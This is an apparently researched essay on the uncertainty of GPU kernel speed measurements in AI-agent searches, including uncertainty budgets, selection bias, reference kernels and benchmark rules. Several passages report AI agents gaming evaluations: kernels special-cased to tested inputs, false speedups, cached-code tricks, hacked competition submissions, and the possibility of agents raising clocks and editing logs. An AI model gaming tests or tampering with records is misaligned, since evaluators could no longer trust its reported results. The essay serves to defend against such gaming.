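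| Temperature | The two chips differed by at most 3.5 °C | B | 2.0 °C | 0.1% per °C | 0.2% |
| Inputs | The speedup varied over 20 sets of realistic inputs, and the test used one | A | 0.5% | 1 | 0.5% |
| Device | An earlier experiment compared GPUs of this model | A | 1.5% | 1 | 1.5% |
| CPU placement | Launch delays differed by at most 0.7 µs | B | 0.4 µs | 1% per µs | 0.4% |
| Repeatability | 25 speedups had a standard deviation of 2.5% | A | 0.5% | 1 | 0.5% |

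The evaluator can measure a sensitivity coefficient by changing one condition at a time. For the clock, the evaluator times the candidate at 1,450 and 1,550 MHz and keeps the baseline's clock fixed. If the speedup rises by 4 per cent over those 100 MHz, the coefficient is 0.04 per cent per MHz. The coefficient depends on the code, so the evaluator should measure it for each candidate rather than reuse an old value.

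The temperature row excludes any effect that temperature has through clock speed. A warm chip may lower its clock speed, but the clock row already includes that, and counting it twice would overstate the total.

If the sources are independent, their squared contributions add up:

u_c² = 0.3² + 0.2² + 0.5² + 1.5² + 0.4² + 0.5² = 3.04

The combined standard uncertainty, u_c, is the square root of this, about 1.7 per cent. Adding the contributions directly would give 3.4 per cent, but independent errors seldom all have the same sign.

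The evaluator multiplies u_c by a coverage factor, usually 2, to get the expanded uncertainty, here 3.5 per cent. If the combined errors are roughly normal, a factor of 2 gives a range around the measured gain that has about a 95 per cent probability of containing the true gain. In this case the range runs from a slowdown of 0.5 per cent to an improvement of 6.5 per cent, so this measurement doesn't establish that the candidate is faster.

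A coverage factor of 2 also assumes that the evaluator knows the largest contributions well. If the device figure of 1.5 per cent comes from only four GPUs, it has three degrees of freedom, one fewer than the number of GPUs. The guide's formula for this situation is

ν_eff = u_c⁴ / Σ(u_i⁴ / ν_i)

where u_i is each contribution and ν_i its degrees of freedom. The budget as a whole then has about five effective degrees of freedom, which requires a coverage factor of 2.57 and increases the expanded uncertainty to 4.5 per cent.

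### Shared errors

The sum of squares gives the wrong total uncertainty when errors are correlated. JCGM illustrates this with ten resistors of 1,000 ohms each, all calibrated against the same standard, whose uncertainty is 0.1 ohms. An error in the standard makes all ten values wrong in the same direction, so the resistors have a total uncertainty of 1 ohm when connected in series. The rule for independent errors would give only 0.32 ohms.

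The general formula adds a term for each pair of inputs:

u_c² = Σ c_i² u_i² + 2 Σ c_i c_j u_i u_j r_ij

Here c_i is a sensitivity coefficient, and r_ij is the correlation between inputs i and j, from −1 to 1. If a benchmark compares 100 kernels with stored baselines and times all of them on one GPU, an unusually fast GPU raises all 100 speedups. The device's contribution to the uncertainty in the average speedup therefore stays at 1.5 per cent, whereas 100 independent errors would average down to 0.15 per cent.

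In a speedup, the two runtimes have sensitivity coefficients of opposite sign, so an error they share cancels. Running both versions on the same device therefore removes the device row from the uncertainty budget. The remaining contributions combine to 0.9 per cent, and the expanded uncertainty falls to 1.8 per cent, so a gain of 3 per cent is now clearly larger than the uncertainty.

However, the paired result applies only to the device the evaluator tested. A claim about the GPU model in general needs a new row for how much the speedup itself varies between devices. If that variation is 0.5 per cent, the expanded uncertainty is 2.0 per cent, and the gain is still resolved.

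### Which condition to control first

The squares make the largest contribution dominate the total. For the budget with all six sources, removing one of them completely would have these effects:

| Source removed | Its share of u_c² | Expanded uncertainty without it |
|---|---|---|
| Device | 74% | 1.8% |
| Inputs | 8% | 3.3% |
| Repeatability | 8% | 3.3% |
| CPU placement | 5% | 3.4% |
| Clock | 3% | 3.4% |
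| Temperature | 1% | 3.5% |

The evaluator should deal with the device first. Removing the other five sources together would still leave an expanded uncertainty of 3.0 per cent, so no amount of cooling or repetition would resolve the gain. Once the device's contribution is removed, inputs and repeatability are the largest sources, each making up about a third of the remaining total, and more runs become worthwhile. Four times as many runs would reduce the expanded uncertainty from 1.8 to about 1.6 per cent.

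Many harnesses control only repeatability. The harness in *GPU Forecasters* (2026), a paper that uses language models to predict kernel runtimes, can stop timing once the standard error is below 0.1 per cent of the mean. If the repeatability row in the example were 0.1 per cent, the expanded uncertainty would still be 3.3 per cent. The harness can also stop after three readings. A standard deviation from three readings is uncertain by about half its value, so the harness will sometimes stop because the first few readings happened to agree.

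*Towards Accurate MHz Core Loss Measurements* recommends starting an uncertainty budget with large, coarse estimates. Even if temperature mattered twice as much as the evaluator thought, the total would hardly change, so only the largest rows deserve a careful experiment. This matters because measurements are scarce in an agent's search. Qu and colleagues concluded that the rate of reliable measurements, not the number of agents, limited how far their search could scale.

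The evaluator can test the whole budget by repeating the comparison with different devices, inputs and CPU cores. If the results scatter by much more than 1.7 per cent, the budget is missing a source of uncertainty or the value in one of its rows is too small.

### A score that magnifies timing errors

A timing error of 1 per cent changes a speedup by about 1 per cent, but other scores can be much more sensitive. The SOL score (for "speed of light"), which Lin and colleagues introduced with SOL-ExecBench, compares a candidate with both a baseline and the shortest time the hardware would allow:

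S = (T_b − T_SOL) / [(T_k − T_SOL) + (T_b − T_SOL)]

T_k is the candidate's runtime, T_b the baseline's, and T_SOL the hardware bound. A candidate as fast as the baseline scores 0.5, and one that reaches the bound scores 1. With a bound of 50 microseconds, a baseline of 60 and a candidate of 55, the score is 10/15, or 0.667. If the harness measures the candidate's runtime as 3 per cent too low, it records 53.35 microseconds and calculates a score of 10/13.35, or 0.749, which is 12 per cent too high.

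The relative sensitivity of the score to the candidate's runtime is

−T_k / (T_k + T_b − 2T_SOL)

In the example this is −55/15, or about −3.7. The formula subtracts the bound from both runtimes, and the 3 per cent error is a large part of the few microseconds left. The effect is much weaker when the baseline is far from the bound, even for candidates with the same score:

| Bound | Baseline | Candidate | Score | Score if the timing is 3% too low |
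|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 µs | 60 µs | 55 µs | 0.667 | 0.749 |
| 50 µs | 100 µs | 75 µs | 0.667 | 0.687 |
| 6 µs | 60 µs | 33 µs | 0.667 | 0.675 |

The last row is closest to the current benchmark. Qu and colleagues report that a perfect kernel would be about 10 times as fast as the baseline on the benchmark's two largest groups of problems and 38 times as fast on the problems that use low-precision numbers. Sensitivity could grow as the benchmark develops, because Lin and colleagues may replace the baselines with faster ones. Once a problem's baseline gets close to the bound, they consider the problem solved and stop evaluating new submissions, which avoids the most extreme cases.

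Even a low sensitivity to timing errors matters when the leading scores are close. The kernels by Qu and colleagues led the board for single operations in November 2026 with a mean score of 0.823339. If a problem's baseline takes 10 times as long as the bound, a timing error of 1 per cent changes such a score by about 0.002. An error shared by all problems, such as one caused by an unusually fast GPU, would therefore change the third decimal place of the mean, so the last three of its six decimal places mean little.

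Pairing cancels an error shared by both runtimes when calculating the speedup. It only partly cancels the error in the SOL score, because the hardware bound is calculated and doesn't change with the timings. If both runtimes in the first example are 3 per cent too low, the speedup stays at 1.09, but the score rises from 0.667 to 0.710.

The bound is also uncertain because it depends on what the analysis assumes about memory traffic. *SOLAR* (Huang, Damani and colleagues, 2026) describes the NVIDIA software that calculates it. In one case from the paper, the bound is 1.00 microseconds if each operation writes its result to main memory and 0.82 microseconds if the program combines the operations. Lowering the bound in the first example by the same proportion, from 50 to 41 microseconds, would reduce the score from 0.667 to 0.576. Candidates for the same problem share a bound, so their order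 on that problem wouldn't change, but the order of two agents by average score over many problems could.

A timing error can also trigger the benchmark's check for runtimes below the bound. With a bound of 50 microseconds, a legitimate kernel that takes 51 would trigger the check if its measured time were 3 per cent too low.

### Noise that raises the average score

In the example with a bound of 50, a timing that is 3 per cent too low raises the score by 0.082, while one that is 3 per cent too high lowers it by 0.066. Random timing errors that average to zero therefore make the average score slightly too high. The expected excess is half the second derivative of the score formula times the variance of the runtime, or about 0.008 when the standard deviation is 3 per cent.

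This excess is negligible for a single problem, where the score has a standard uncertainty of 0.073. Averaging over 94 such problems reduces the uncertainty to just under 0.008 if their errors are independent, but the excess stays the same.

The GUM's main text long omitted the corresponding effect on a result. Bich and Pennecchi (2025), in *Amending an inconsistency in JCGM 100:2008 (GUM 1995 with minor corrections)*, describe the amendment that addresses it as the first in thirty years. Their example adds the squares of two quantities, each estimated as 0 with a standard uncertainty of 0.005. The usual method gives a result of zero with no uncertainty. But the sum can't be negative and is almost certainly positive, and the more complete calculation gives 0.00005 with an uncertainty of the same size. JCGM's *Evaluation of measurement data* (2025), a draft of the amendment, adds the second-derivative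 term to the estimate. The ISO/IEC edition (2026) is dated 27 July 2026.

The amendment's term gives the mean of all scores consistent with one noisy runtime. Adding it would not remove the excess from a benchmark's average, and in this example would raise the score by another 0.008. It is better to average the runtimes first and calculate the score once, which reduces the excess to 0.0003 with 25 independent runs. A note in the 2008 guide suggests that averaging separately calculated results may be preferable for a nonlinear formula, but with timing noise this would keep the full excess.

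For a strongly curved formula, a Monte Carlo calculation is more reliable than sensitivity coefficients. A computer draws thousands of random values for the inputs from their assumed distributions, calculates a score for each draw and reports the range that contains the middle 95 per cent of the scores. In the example, this range is 0.55 to 0.85, whereas the sensitivity coefficient gives 0.52 to 0.81. Bich (2025), in *Motivation for AMENDMENT 1 to JCGM 100:2008 (GUM:1995 with minor corrections)*, calls the Monte Carlo method authoritative when nothing is known about the measurand beforehand.

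### Why the standard method falls short with an agent

The budget relies on JCGM's assumption that random errors average to zero, and that the remaining systematic errors do too once the evaluator has corrected for known effects. This is reasonable for a steel rod, which stays the same however often a machinist measures it, but less so for a program that an agent rewrites after every reading, keeping the version with the best reading.

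Suppose an agent times 1,000 equally fast candidates on one GPU, and the evaluator enters the winner's reading into the uncertainty budget. The repeatability row covers an error of 0.5 per cent in either direction, but selection bias has raised the expected reading by 1.6 per cent, and the budget does not account for it.

The bias is larger if a scheduler assigns each candidate to a random GPU from a large pool, because the agent then also favours candidates that ran on fast GPUs. In the worked budget, the speeds of individual GPUs have a standard deviation of about 1.1 per cent. The bias from 1,000 candidates would be about 3.8 per cent, which is more than the expanded uncertainty.

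An error can also depend on the code being measured. If a long compilation lets the chip cool, all 25 of a candidate's runs may be too fast by a similar amount. The runs would differ little from each other, so the repeatability row would show little uncertainty despite the error. The Type B rows have a related weakness because they treat all values between two limits as equally likely, while a search may find whichever end of the range gives the higher score.

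The budget cannot cover deliberate interference with the timer either. JCGM states that an evaluation of uncertainty cannot account for an unrecognised systematic effect. For example, no reasonable uncertainty for clocks or temperature would have covered the false speedups in CUDA-L1's training. An uncertainty of 1.8 per cent therefore applies only if the timing is free of such interference, which the evaluator has to establish separately.

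### Remedies and their limits

The simplest remedy for selection bias is for the evaluator to time the winner again and report only the new reading. The random errors in that reading had no influence on the choice, so they average to zero, and the repeatability row is valid again. Retiming does not remove errors that stay the same between measurements, such as the advantage of a long compilation. Selection bias also returns if the evaluator uses the new readings to choose. For example, timing ten equally fast finalists again and reporting the best would bring back a bias of about 0.8 per cent.

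The search by Qu and colleagues shows how to keep the two measurements apart, though the separation was not complete. The benchmark's site timed the submitted kernels again, and the agents received no official scores or ranks. However, the people running the search used the public standings to decide what to submit and where to spend computing time.

For conditions that the agent may influence, the evaluator can replace the standard uncertainties with worst-case limits and add them directly. In the paired version of the budget, the largest possible advantages are:

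1. The clock can add 13 MHz × 0.04 per cent, or 0.52 per cent.
2. The temperature can add 3.5 °C × 0.1 per cent, or 0.35 per cent.
3. CPU placement can add 0.70 per cent.

Together, the three conditions could raise the speedup by 1.6 per cent. The uncertainties from inputs and repeatability still combine as squares, giving an expanded uncertainty of 1.4 per cent. Subtracting both figures from the measured gain of 3 per cent leaves approximately zero, whereas the ordinary paired budget left a gain of at least 1.2 per cent. The evaluator could claim the gain if the conditions varied at random, but not if the agent may have pushed all three to their limits.

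This calculation also changes which condition to control first. After pairing, CPU placement contributes less to the ordinary uncertainty budget than repeatability does, but it could give an agent the largest advantage in the worst case, so pinning the cores would help more than adding runs.

Worst-case limits are pessimistic because an agent will rarely gain the full advantage from every condition at once. They may still be too low, because they cover only the listed conditions and depend on sensitivity coefficients that the agent can change by rewriting the code. For example, a candidate whose speed depends entirely on the clock would gain up to 0.87 per cent from the same 13 MHz.

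If the evaluator knows the size of a bias, correcting for it leaves less uncertainty than applying a worst-case limit. Qu and colleagues corrected the timings from their unlocked GPUs. They hid the correction from the agents, which could otherwise have searched for kernels that it made look faster than they were. Kernels respond differently to changes in clock speed, so the uncertainty budget still needs a row for the error that a single correction factor leaves.

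Timing the winner again corrects for selection bias more dependably than calculating a correction. The calculation requires the number of candidates, the size of the noise and the spread of the candidates' true speeds. Failed or repeated attempts may be missing from an agent's log, and many candidates are small variations of one another, so 1,000 attempts may behave like far fewer independent ones. Timing the winner again requires none of this information and usually takes only a few minutes.

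## Checking that the conditions held, and reporting them

An uncertainty budget that allows for a 13 MHz clock difference is right only if the two clocks stayed that close. The evaluator needs a record of what the machine did during the timed runs, because a GPU can override a clock lock or exceed its power cap, and the configuration file wouldn't show either. Readers need enough of that record to judge the result.

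### What to record during a run

| Record | How often | Problem it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Processor and memory clocks | Ten times a second | A lock that failed |
| Throttling codes | Ten times a second | A power or temperature limit that slowed the chip |
| Power draw and power cap | Ten times a second | A candidate too close to the cap |
| Chip temperature | Once a second | A short warm-up or a cooling fault |
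| Air temperature at the server's inlet | Four times a minute | An unusually cold or hot room |
| Other processes and the harness's CPU core | Once a second | A competing job, or a move to another core |
| Serial numbers, driver and firmware versions | At the start and end | A change of machine or software |

Ten readings a second are too few to follow a controller that adjusts the clock every millisecond or two. Some GPUs keep a running total of the time they have spent throttled, which includes throttling that happens between readings. The monitoring program uses CPU time, so it should run on different cores from the harness.

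The serial number matters because every server has a label such as "GPU 0". Zhang and colleagues had to repeat at least 11 agent sessions because the agents had worked on a GPU that returned an error on every call. That kind of fault is easy to notice, but a GPU that is 7 per cent slow still gives correct answers. The evaluator can find the sessions it affected only if the records identify the device.

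Research papers often describe the machine well. *Ave* (2026), which presents a system for optimizing GPU kernels, lists the processors, memory, operating system and software versions of its two servers. It also reports a one-second warm-up, at least 100 timed runs, and the CPU socket each process was pinned to. A reader would also want the recorded clocks, power and temperatures to judge a gain of 2 per cent.

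### Keeping the agent away from the settings and the records

An agent that can change the processor's clock speed can raise it for its own runs, and can hide the change if it can also edit the log. The evaluator should therefore run submitted code without administrator rights, set clock speeds from a separate account, and send the log straight to another machine.

Established benchmarks already separate the controls from the system under test. SPECpower, a benchmark published by an industry group called the Standard Performance Evaluation Corporation (SPEC), measures the energy efficiency of servers. SPEC requires the controller to run on a separate physical machine from the server it tests, and forbids anyone to adjust the server or its surroundings during a run.

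In *RealisticTritonBench* (2026), a benchmark of kernels for real AI frameworks, the timing program and the accuracy check run in separate processes that the submitted kernel can't reach. Gao and colleagues made such protections part of CANN Bench's specification instead of leaving them to leaderboard review. They also restrict submissions that use several GPU queues at once until their tools can reliably observe all the queues.

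*Achieving Extreme Efficiency through Specialized GPU Kernel Generation*, by Li, Khudia and Jin, describes Proteus, a system for generating kernels at the software company Databricks. One of its candidates seemed to take little time because it reused compiled code from an earlier attempt. Another replayed a recorded batch of launches as a single unit, while the baseline launched each piece separately. Proteus now clears leftover compiled code and, when a result needs checking, compares timings from GPU time stamps, the ordinary clock and NVIDIA's profiling interface. Li, Khudia and Jin accept a score only if the agent did not measure it.

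Even with separation, an agent can affect the chip's temperature through the code it submits, so the evaluator also has to decide when to run the final timing and check the chip's state beforehand.

### A reference kernel that detects drift

A reference kernel is a program that the evaluator times at intervals. Its code never changes, so a change in its runtime suggests that the machine has changed. Metrologists use check standards in the same way, for instance by weighing the same piece of metal every morning.

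Suppose the evaluator times a compute-bound reference kernel in 20 sessions under accepted conditions. Its mean time is 1,000 microseconds, and the readings have a standard deviation of 2 microseconds. A workable rule for later sessions on that host is:

1. Bring the chip to the agreed temperature and time the reference kernel before the first candidate, every ten minutes after that, and at the end.
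2. Reject the session if any reading is more than three standard deviations from the mean, which means below 994 or above 1,006 microseconds.
3. Also reject it if the first and last readings differ by more than 8.5 microseconds, which is three standard deviations of a difference between two readings.
4. Discard every result from a rejected session, find the cause and repeat the whole session.

| Minutes into the session | Reference kernel | Within the limits? |
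|---|---|---|
| 0 | 998.9 µs | Yes |
| 10 | 1,001.2 µs | Yes |
| 20 | 1,003.0 µs | Yes |
| 30 | 1,005.1 µs | Yes |
| 40 | 1,008.4 µs | No |

This invented session fails at 40 minutes, and the steady rise suggests that the host was warming up throughout. The reference kernel can help find the cause if it also counts clock ticks. It takes 1.5 million ticks at 1,500 MHz. If the last run still took 1.5 million, the clock must have fallen to about 1,487 MHz. A higher count at an unchanged clock speed would suggest slower memory or a competing job.

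With five readings in a session, the second step rejects a good session about 1.3 per cent of the time, assuming normally distributed readings. A single reading detects a 1 per cent slowdown about 98 per cent of the time, but a 0.5 per cent slowdown only 31 per cent of the time. The rule is therefore precise enough to judge a gain of 3 per cent but not one of 0.5 per cent. A second, memory-bound reference kernel is worth adding because a compute-bound one may not be affected by a change in memory speed.

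Rejecting a session can also benefit an agent. If the agent's kernel happened to run slowly in that session, the agent gets another chance at a good reading. The evaluator should decide whether to reject a session using only the reference readings, before looking at the candidates' times, and should report how many sessions it rejected.

The check misses disturbances that start and end between two readings, and anything that affects only one candidate, such as the burst of speed after a long compilation.

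### Testing finalists under new conditions

The best evidence for changing the conditions before the final measurement comes from Gallego's (2026) study of input settings, *Gaming Without an Attacker*. Three language models optimized kernels for 22 scientific and cryptographic tasks on an Apple M1 Pro chip. In each round, the model revised the current kernel, and the search kept the new version if it scored higher on a few known settings, such as problem sizes. Gallego then tested the winning kernel on one setting that the search had never used for scoring.

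In 53 cases, the winner was at least 5 per cent faster than the starting kernel on the known settings. In 16 of these (30 per cent), the gain disappeared on the new setting or the kernel gave wrong answers, although no one had asked the models to exploit the test.

| Why the gain did not carry over | Cases | Example: known settings | Same kernel: new setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| The kernel was tuned only for the tested settings | 9 | 2.95 times as fast | 0.23 times |
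| It gave wrong answers on untested settings | 2 | 36.5 times | Wrong answer |
| Its strategy suited only the tested data or sizes | 3 | 6.87 times | 1.02 times |
| The hardware left no room for a gain on the new setting | 2 | 1.40 times | 1.01 times |

The two cases in the last row are harmless, so over-adaptation accounts for 14 of the 53 wins, or 26 per cent. Most of the nine kernels in the first row checked for the tested values and used slower code for everything else. One, which had no such check, sped up a shared subroutine in a way that worked when the kernel used it three times per thread. On the new setting, the kernel used it 15 times and ran at about a third of its original speed. Reading the code would probably not have revealed this slowdown.

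The 30 per cent also leaves out kernels that passed because their task descriptions accidentally named the hidden setting. Four winning kernels contained special code for that setting. Gallego repeated the searches for those tasks with and without the leaked information, and the special code disappeared without it. In one pair of searches, the speedup on the hidden setting fell from 2.31 with the leak to 0.68 without it.

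The exact rate is uncertain. If the 53 cases were independent, the 95 per cent confidence interval would run from about 20 to 44 per cent. All 53 come from one chip, with a single search per model and task. The study shows that a search can produce a solution that relies on whatever the test holds constant, as Thompson's circuit relied on its piece of silicon. But it varied inputs rather than temperatures or hosts, so it doesn't measure how often a GPU kernel comes to rely on a particular host.

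Gallego recommends hidden input settings that a model can't easily guess. Two of the size tests worked because the new sizes were not powers of two. The final test should also measure speed, because eight of the nine kernels in the first row gave correct answers on the new setting but ran slower than the original.

For hosts, the evaluator can do the following:

1. Choose one finalist and store a checksum of its code.
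2. Pick five hosts at random from those that the search never used.
3. Run the reference kernel on each, then time the baseline and the finalist in alternating blocks with new inputs.
4. Report all five speedups and their mean, whatever they turn out to be.

An evaluator who wants to compare several finalists can choose between them on two more hosts and keep the five for the report.

If the speedup varies between hosts with a standard deviation of 0.5 per cent, five hosts give an expanded uncertainty of about 0.6 per cent. Choosing the hosts at random also prevents anyone from picking an unusually good chip. EEMBC, a consortium that publishes benchmarks for embedded processors, addresses this by requiring a "typical" part, such as the median of a large sample. Random selection is easier because it doesn't require measuring a large sample first.

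### Checks against physical limits

An evaluator can calculate by hand the shortest runtime the hardware allows. SOL-ExecBench uses this limit to flag impossible results. Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1*, an update to a widely used set of kernel-writing tasks, works through an example for multiplying two 4096 × 4096 matrices of 16-bit numbers on an NVIDIA H100. The multiplication takes about 137 billion operations, and the chip can perform at most 990 trillion a second, so the arithmetic needs at least 0.138 milliseconds. Moving the data needs at least 0.029 milliseconds. The two can overlap, so the longer time is the limit, and a reading below 0.138 milliseconds means something is wrong.

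The check becomes stricter when the clock is locked below the speed assumed in the published peak. If it is 20 per cent lower, the arithmetic takes at least 0.173 milliseconds. *Metal-Sci* (2026), which supplied ten of Gallego's tasks, uses the same kind of limit to score each kernel as a fraction of what the hardware could achieve. The Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab adds that even a kernel that only just reaches the limit deserves a closer look, because the calculation assumes perfect use of the chip.

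Evaluators should investigate a result beyond the limit rather than automatically score it zero. The program may use a method that needs fewer operations, as some of Gemini 4 Neon's programs did.

In *We Let Agents Compete and They Tried to Cheat. KernelGuard*, Baslak, Schultheis and colleagues combined physical limits with other checks in three live AMD kernel competitions. The evaluation code was public, and both people and coding agents took part. KernelGuard first applies fixed rules written by experts and looks for impossible speeds. A language model then examines submissions for exploits, and its most confident findings become new fixed rules, which cost much less to run than the model.

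| Period | Submissions | Hacked submissions | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before KernelGuard | 141,800 | 4,889 | 3.45% |
| After KernelGuard | 40,998 | 152 | 0.37% |

At the old rate, the second period would have contained about 1,400 hacked submissions. Random variation can't explain such a large drop if submissions are independent, but hundreds may come from the same agent. If one agent had sent 4,000 of the earlier hacks, its departure alone would have cut the rate to about 0.65 per cent. Over the two periods' combined 32 days, participants may also have moved on to problems that were harder to exploit, or run out of exploits to try.

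The count also depends on which hacks the checks and reviewers can detect. If participants learned to write hacks that escape detection, the measured rate would fall even though the true rate had not. A stronger test would randomly assign participants to two groups, blocking hacks in one and only recording them in the other. Reviewers would then examine samples from both groups without knowing which group each sample came from.

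KernelGuard probably deterred or blocked many hacks, because the drop was large and the mechanism is plausible. The checks that Baslak and colleagues describe, like SOL-ExecBench's, complement the records of physical conditions but don't replace them.

### What SPEC and MLPerf require

In May, SPEC (2026) released a new edition of SPEC CPU, a benchmark of processors, memory and compilers. Under its current rules, a published result is both an observation and a declaration that others can obtain the same performance. SPEC therefore requires a description of every condition that affects performance, including clock speeds, memory layout, firmware and any power setting that differs from the default. SPEC supplies a tool that examines the system automatically.

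The tester runs each program three times and reports the median, or twice and reports the slower run. A single command must start all the runs for a result, so that nobody can combine the best parts of several sessions.

SPEC also forbids the system from carrying information about a particular program from one run to the next, and bans "benchmark specials", optimizations that work only on the benchmark. One way to show that an optimization is not a benchmark special is to show that it speeds up independently written, real-world code by more than 1.75 per cent, based on medians of ten runs.

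The temperature rules set a minimum so that testers can't gain an advantage from unusually cold air:

| Benchmark | Lowest air temperature allowed | When the rule applies |
|---|---|---|
| SPEC CPU 2026 | 18 °C | Only in runs that measure power |
| SPECpower | 20 °C | Always |
| EEMBC's machine-learning energy benchmark | 21 °C | Always |

SPECpower's software checks the temperature from the start of calibration to the end of the last measurement. It marks a run as invalid if the air was too cold or if more than 2 per cent of the readings failed. The 2022 SPECpower rules also forbid directing extra air at the server in ways that a normal data centre would not. For SPEC CPU, the temperature sensor must be 10 to 50 millimetres in front of the main air inlet and accurate to half a degree.

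These limits exclude extreme cold but still allow a wide range of temperatures. Two compliant SPECpower runs could take place at 20 and 30 °C, and that difference might matter when judging a gain of 1 per cent.

MLPerf is a family of benchmarks for machine-learning systems, run by the consortium MLCommons. According to MLCommons, each submission includes a system description file, logs and source code, and then goes through compliance tests and a review. For power, MLCommons' *MLPerf Inference v2.0* (2022) requires measuring the whole system at the wall socket with the consortium's own software. *MLPerf Power* (2024) describes how 20 organizations developed this approach for systems that use from microwatts to megawatts.

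MLCommons' *MLPerf Results Messaging Guidelines* also require anyone who compares two results to state differences between them, such as the benchmark version, the number of chips and whether MLCommons has verified the results. Agent evaluations could apply the same rule to differences in clock settings or resource limits.

SPEC CPU's rules assume that the tester "is honest", and SPEC has no independent auditors, although it encourages peer review. MLPerf does have auditors, and *MLPerf-Inference Audit Guidelines* (Jiang, 2022) lets them examine anything they find suspicious. In an agent evaluation, the evaluator is the tester who has to be honest, and the agent is more like a compiler that might contain optimizations that target the benchmark specifically. SPEC's rules against such optimizations therefore transfer more easily than its rules about self-reported settings.

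| Existing rule | What carries over to agents | What the evaluator has to add |
|---|---|---|
| Median of three runs (SPEC CPU) | It makes one lucky run less important | A final measurement. With 1,000 equal candidates and 2% noise, the best median is still about 4% too high |
| One continuous session (SPEC CPU) | It prevents mixing the best parts of several sessions | A count of abandoned sessions |
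| No memory of earlier runs (SPEC CPU) | It bans saved answers | New processes and new inputs |
| No benchmark specials (SPEC CPU) | It bans code that works only on the test | Hidden settings, since the agent may produce thousands of versions |
| Automatic temperature checks (SPECpower) | They work without trusting anyone's report | A narrower range |
| System description from the submitter (SPEC CPU, MLPerf) | The list of items is useful | Collection by the harness, because the original rule relies on honesty |

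In the Student Cluster Competition (2023), a team that changed its hardware after certification, even by switching a server on or off, had to rerun three benchmarks. This rule doesn't depend on trusting what participants say about their hardware. An evaluator can similarly recalibrate the reference kernel after every repair or update.

### A proposed minimum standard

The values in this table suit a comparison of two GPU kernels at a locked clock, in which the evaluator wants to detect a gain of about 2 per cent. The last column separates existing rules and recommendations from new proposals.

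| Condition | Reference value or range | Tolerance | How to verify it | What to report | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clocks | Processor and memory locked at speeds that every finalist can hold | 1%, with no throttling codes | Log outside the agent's reach | Set values, lowest and highest readings | Disclosure: SPEC CPU. Rest: proposal |
| Power cap | Manufacturer's default or the production value | No change, and draw below 95% of the cap | Power log | Cap and highest draw | Disclosure: SPEC CPU. Rest: proposal |
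| Temperature | Inlet air at 20 °C or above, chip at 50–60 °C | Air within 2 °C during a session | Air sensor near the inlet, chip sensor | Lowest and highest of each | Minimum: SPECpower. Sensor: SPEC CPU. Rest: proposal |
| Warm-up | Same procedure for both versions | Trend below 0.2% over the last ten readings | Saved readings | Duration and final trend | Proposal |
| Inputs | Bit-identical for both versions, and new to the agent in the final test | None | Checksums, and a correctness check on every set | Sizes, number format and source of the values | Hidden settings: Gallego. Rest: proposal |
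| Device and host | Stated GPU model, no other jobs | Reference kernel within 0.6% of its usual time on that host | Harness reads serial numbers and processes | Hardware, software versions, rejected sessions | System information: SPEC CPU. Rest: proposal |
| Resource limits | Same guaranteed and maximum resources for every agent | None | Container and harness logs | All limits, and how often agents reached them | Separate floor and ceiling: Anthropic. Rest: proposal |
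| Candidates tried | Every timed version counts | None | Counter in the harness | Total, failures and best search reading | Proposal |
| Final re-measurement | One finalist on five random hosts new to the search | Expanded uncertainty of at most 1% | Separate account runs it | Result from every host, mean and uncertainty | Proposal |

The proposed tolerances are starting points that an evaluator should adjust after measuring how strongly each condition affects the speedup. For a measurement of sustained production speed, the report should give the recorded clock and chip temperature instead of fixed values.

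Benchmark designers can reduce the effect of launch delays by making tasks larger. The Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab found dozens of KernelBench tasks that ran for only microseconds on an H100 and enlarged them, aiming for runtimes of 1 to 15 milliseconds.

### An example report

All the figures in this report are invented.

| Item | Reported value |
|---|---|
| Result | Speedup of 1.030 ± 0.006 at a fixed clock |
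| Task | Multiplying 16-bit matrices in the mix of sizes that one service receives |
| Clocks | Processor set to 1,400 MHz, recorded at 1,395–1,400 MHz; memory constant; no throttling codes |
| Power | Cap of 700 watts, highest draw 540 watts |
| Temperature | Air 22.4–23.6 °C, chip 52–58 °C |
| Warm-up | 20 seconds before each block, final trend 0.1% |
| Inputs | A different set on each host, none of them available to the agent |
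| Devices and hosts | Five servers with one GPU model, driver and firmware; serial numbers in the attached log |
| Reference kernel | Within 0.4% on all five hosts; one session rejected for a drift of 0.9% and repeated in full |
| Agent's resources | One GPU for eight hours, 16 CPU cores, 64 GB of memory guaranteed and 192 GB at most; no limit reached except time |
| Candidates tried | 1,140 timed, another 212 with wrong answers; best search reading 1.052 |
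| Final re-measurement | 1.031, 1.024, 1.036, 1.027 and 1.032 |

The five final speedups have a standard deviation of 0.46 per cent, so their mean has a standard uncertainty of 0.21 per cent. With only five hosts, the coverage factor is 2.78, which gives the ± 0.006. Inputs changed with the host, so this figure includes some of the variation between inputs.

The clock record allows a separate worst-case calculation. If the candidate always ran 5 MHz faster than the baseline and its speedup changed by 0.04 per cent per MHz, it gained 0.2 per cent from the clock. Subtracting this 0.2 and the uncertainty from the measured 3.0 per cent leaves a gain of at least 2.2 per cent.

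Reporting the best reading from the search shows how much of the original gain disappeared. If single readings had 0.5 per cent noise, choosing the best of 1,140 equally fast candidates would make the winner look about 1.6 per cent faster than it is. That could explain most of the fall from 5.2 to 3.0 per cent. The rest of the fall is about as large as the uncertainty, though the kernel may also have adapted slightly to the search host.

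### Cost, rented machines and realism

If the final measurement takes ten minutes on each of five hosts, it uses 50 minutes of GPU time, or about 10 per cent of an eight-hour search. For a benchmark with 235 problems, that comes to nearly 200 GPU-hours per agent, or less if several problems share a session. An evaluator without that much GPU time can test a random sample of the problems on new hosts. Counting the candidates and saving the clock readings take almost no effort, and even the most reduced version should include them.

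Someone who rents GPUs may be unable to lock the clock, place an air sensor or choose the host. For its CPU 2026 benchmark, SPEC accepts results from rented physical computers, except energy results, if the tester has exclusive, direct access to the whole processor and memory. It requires the provider's name and the machine's location. If the provider doesn't publish details of its network storage, the tester writes "NP", for "not published".

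Agent evaluations could adopt both practices. A report for a run on a rented machine would list the provider, region and recorded clock speeds, and mark the room temperature as unavailable. Such a report could support a claim about a speedup but not about an absolute runtime.

Tight control also makes a test less realistic. SPEC and EEMBC limit this problem by requiring normal room temperatures, rather than the conditions that give the steadiest readings, and EEMBC also requires a typical chip. The proposed standard differs from ordinary use mainly because it locks the clock, so a report meant to guide deployment should also include the speedup measured with the clock unlocked.

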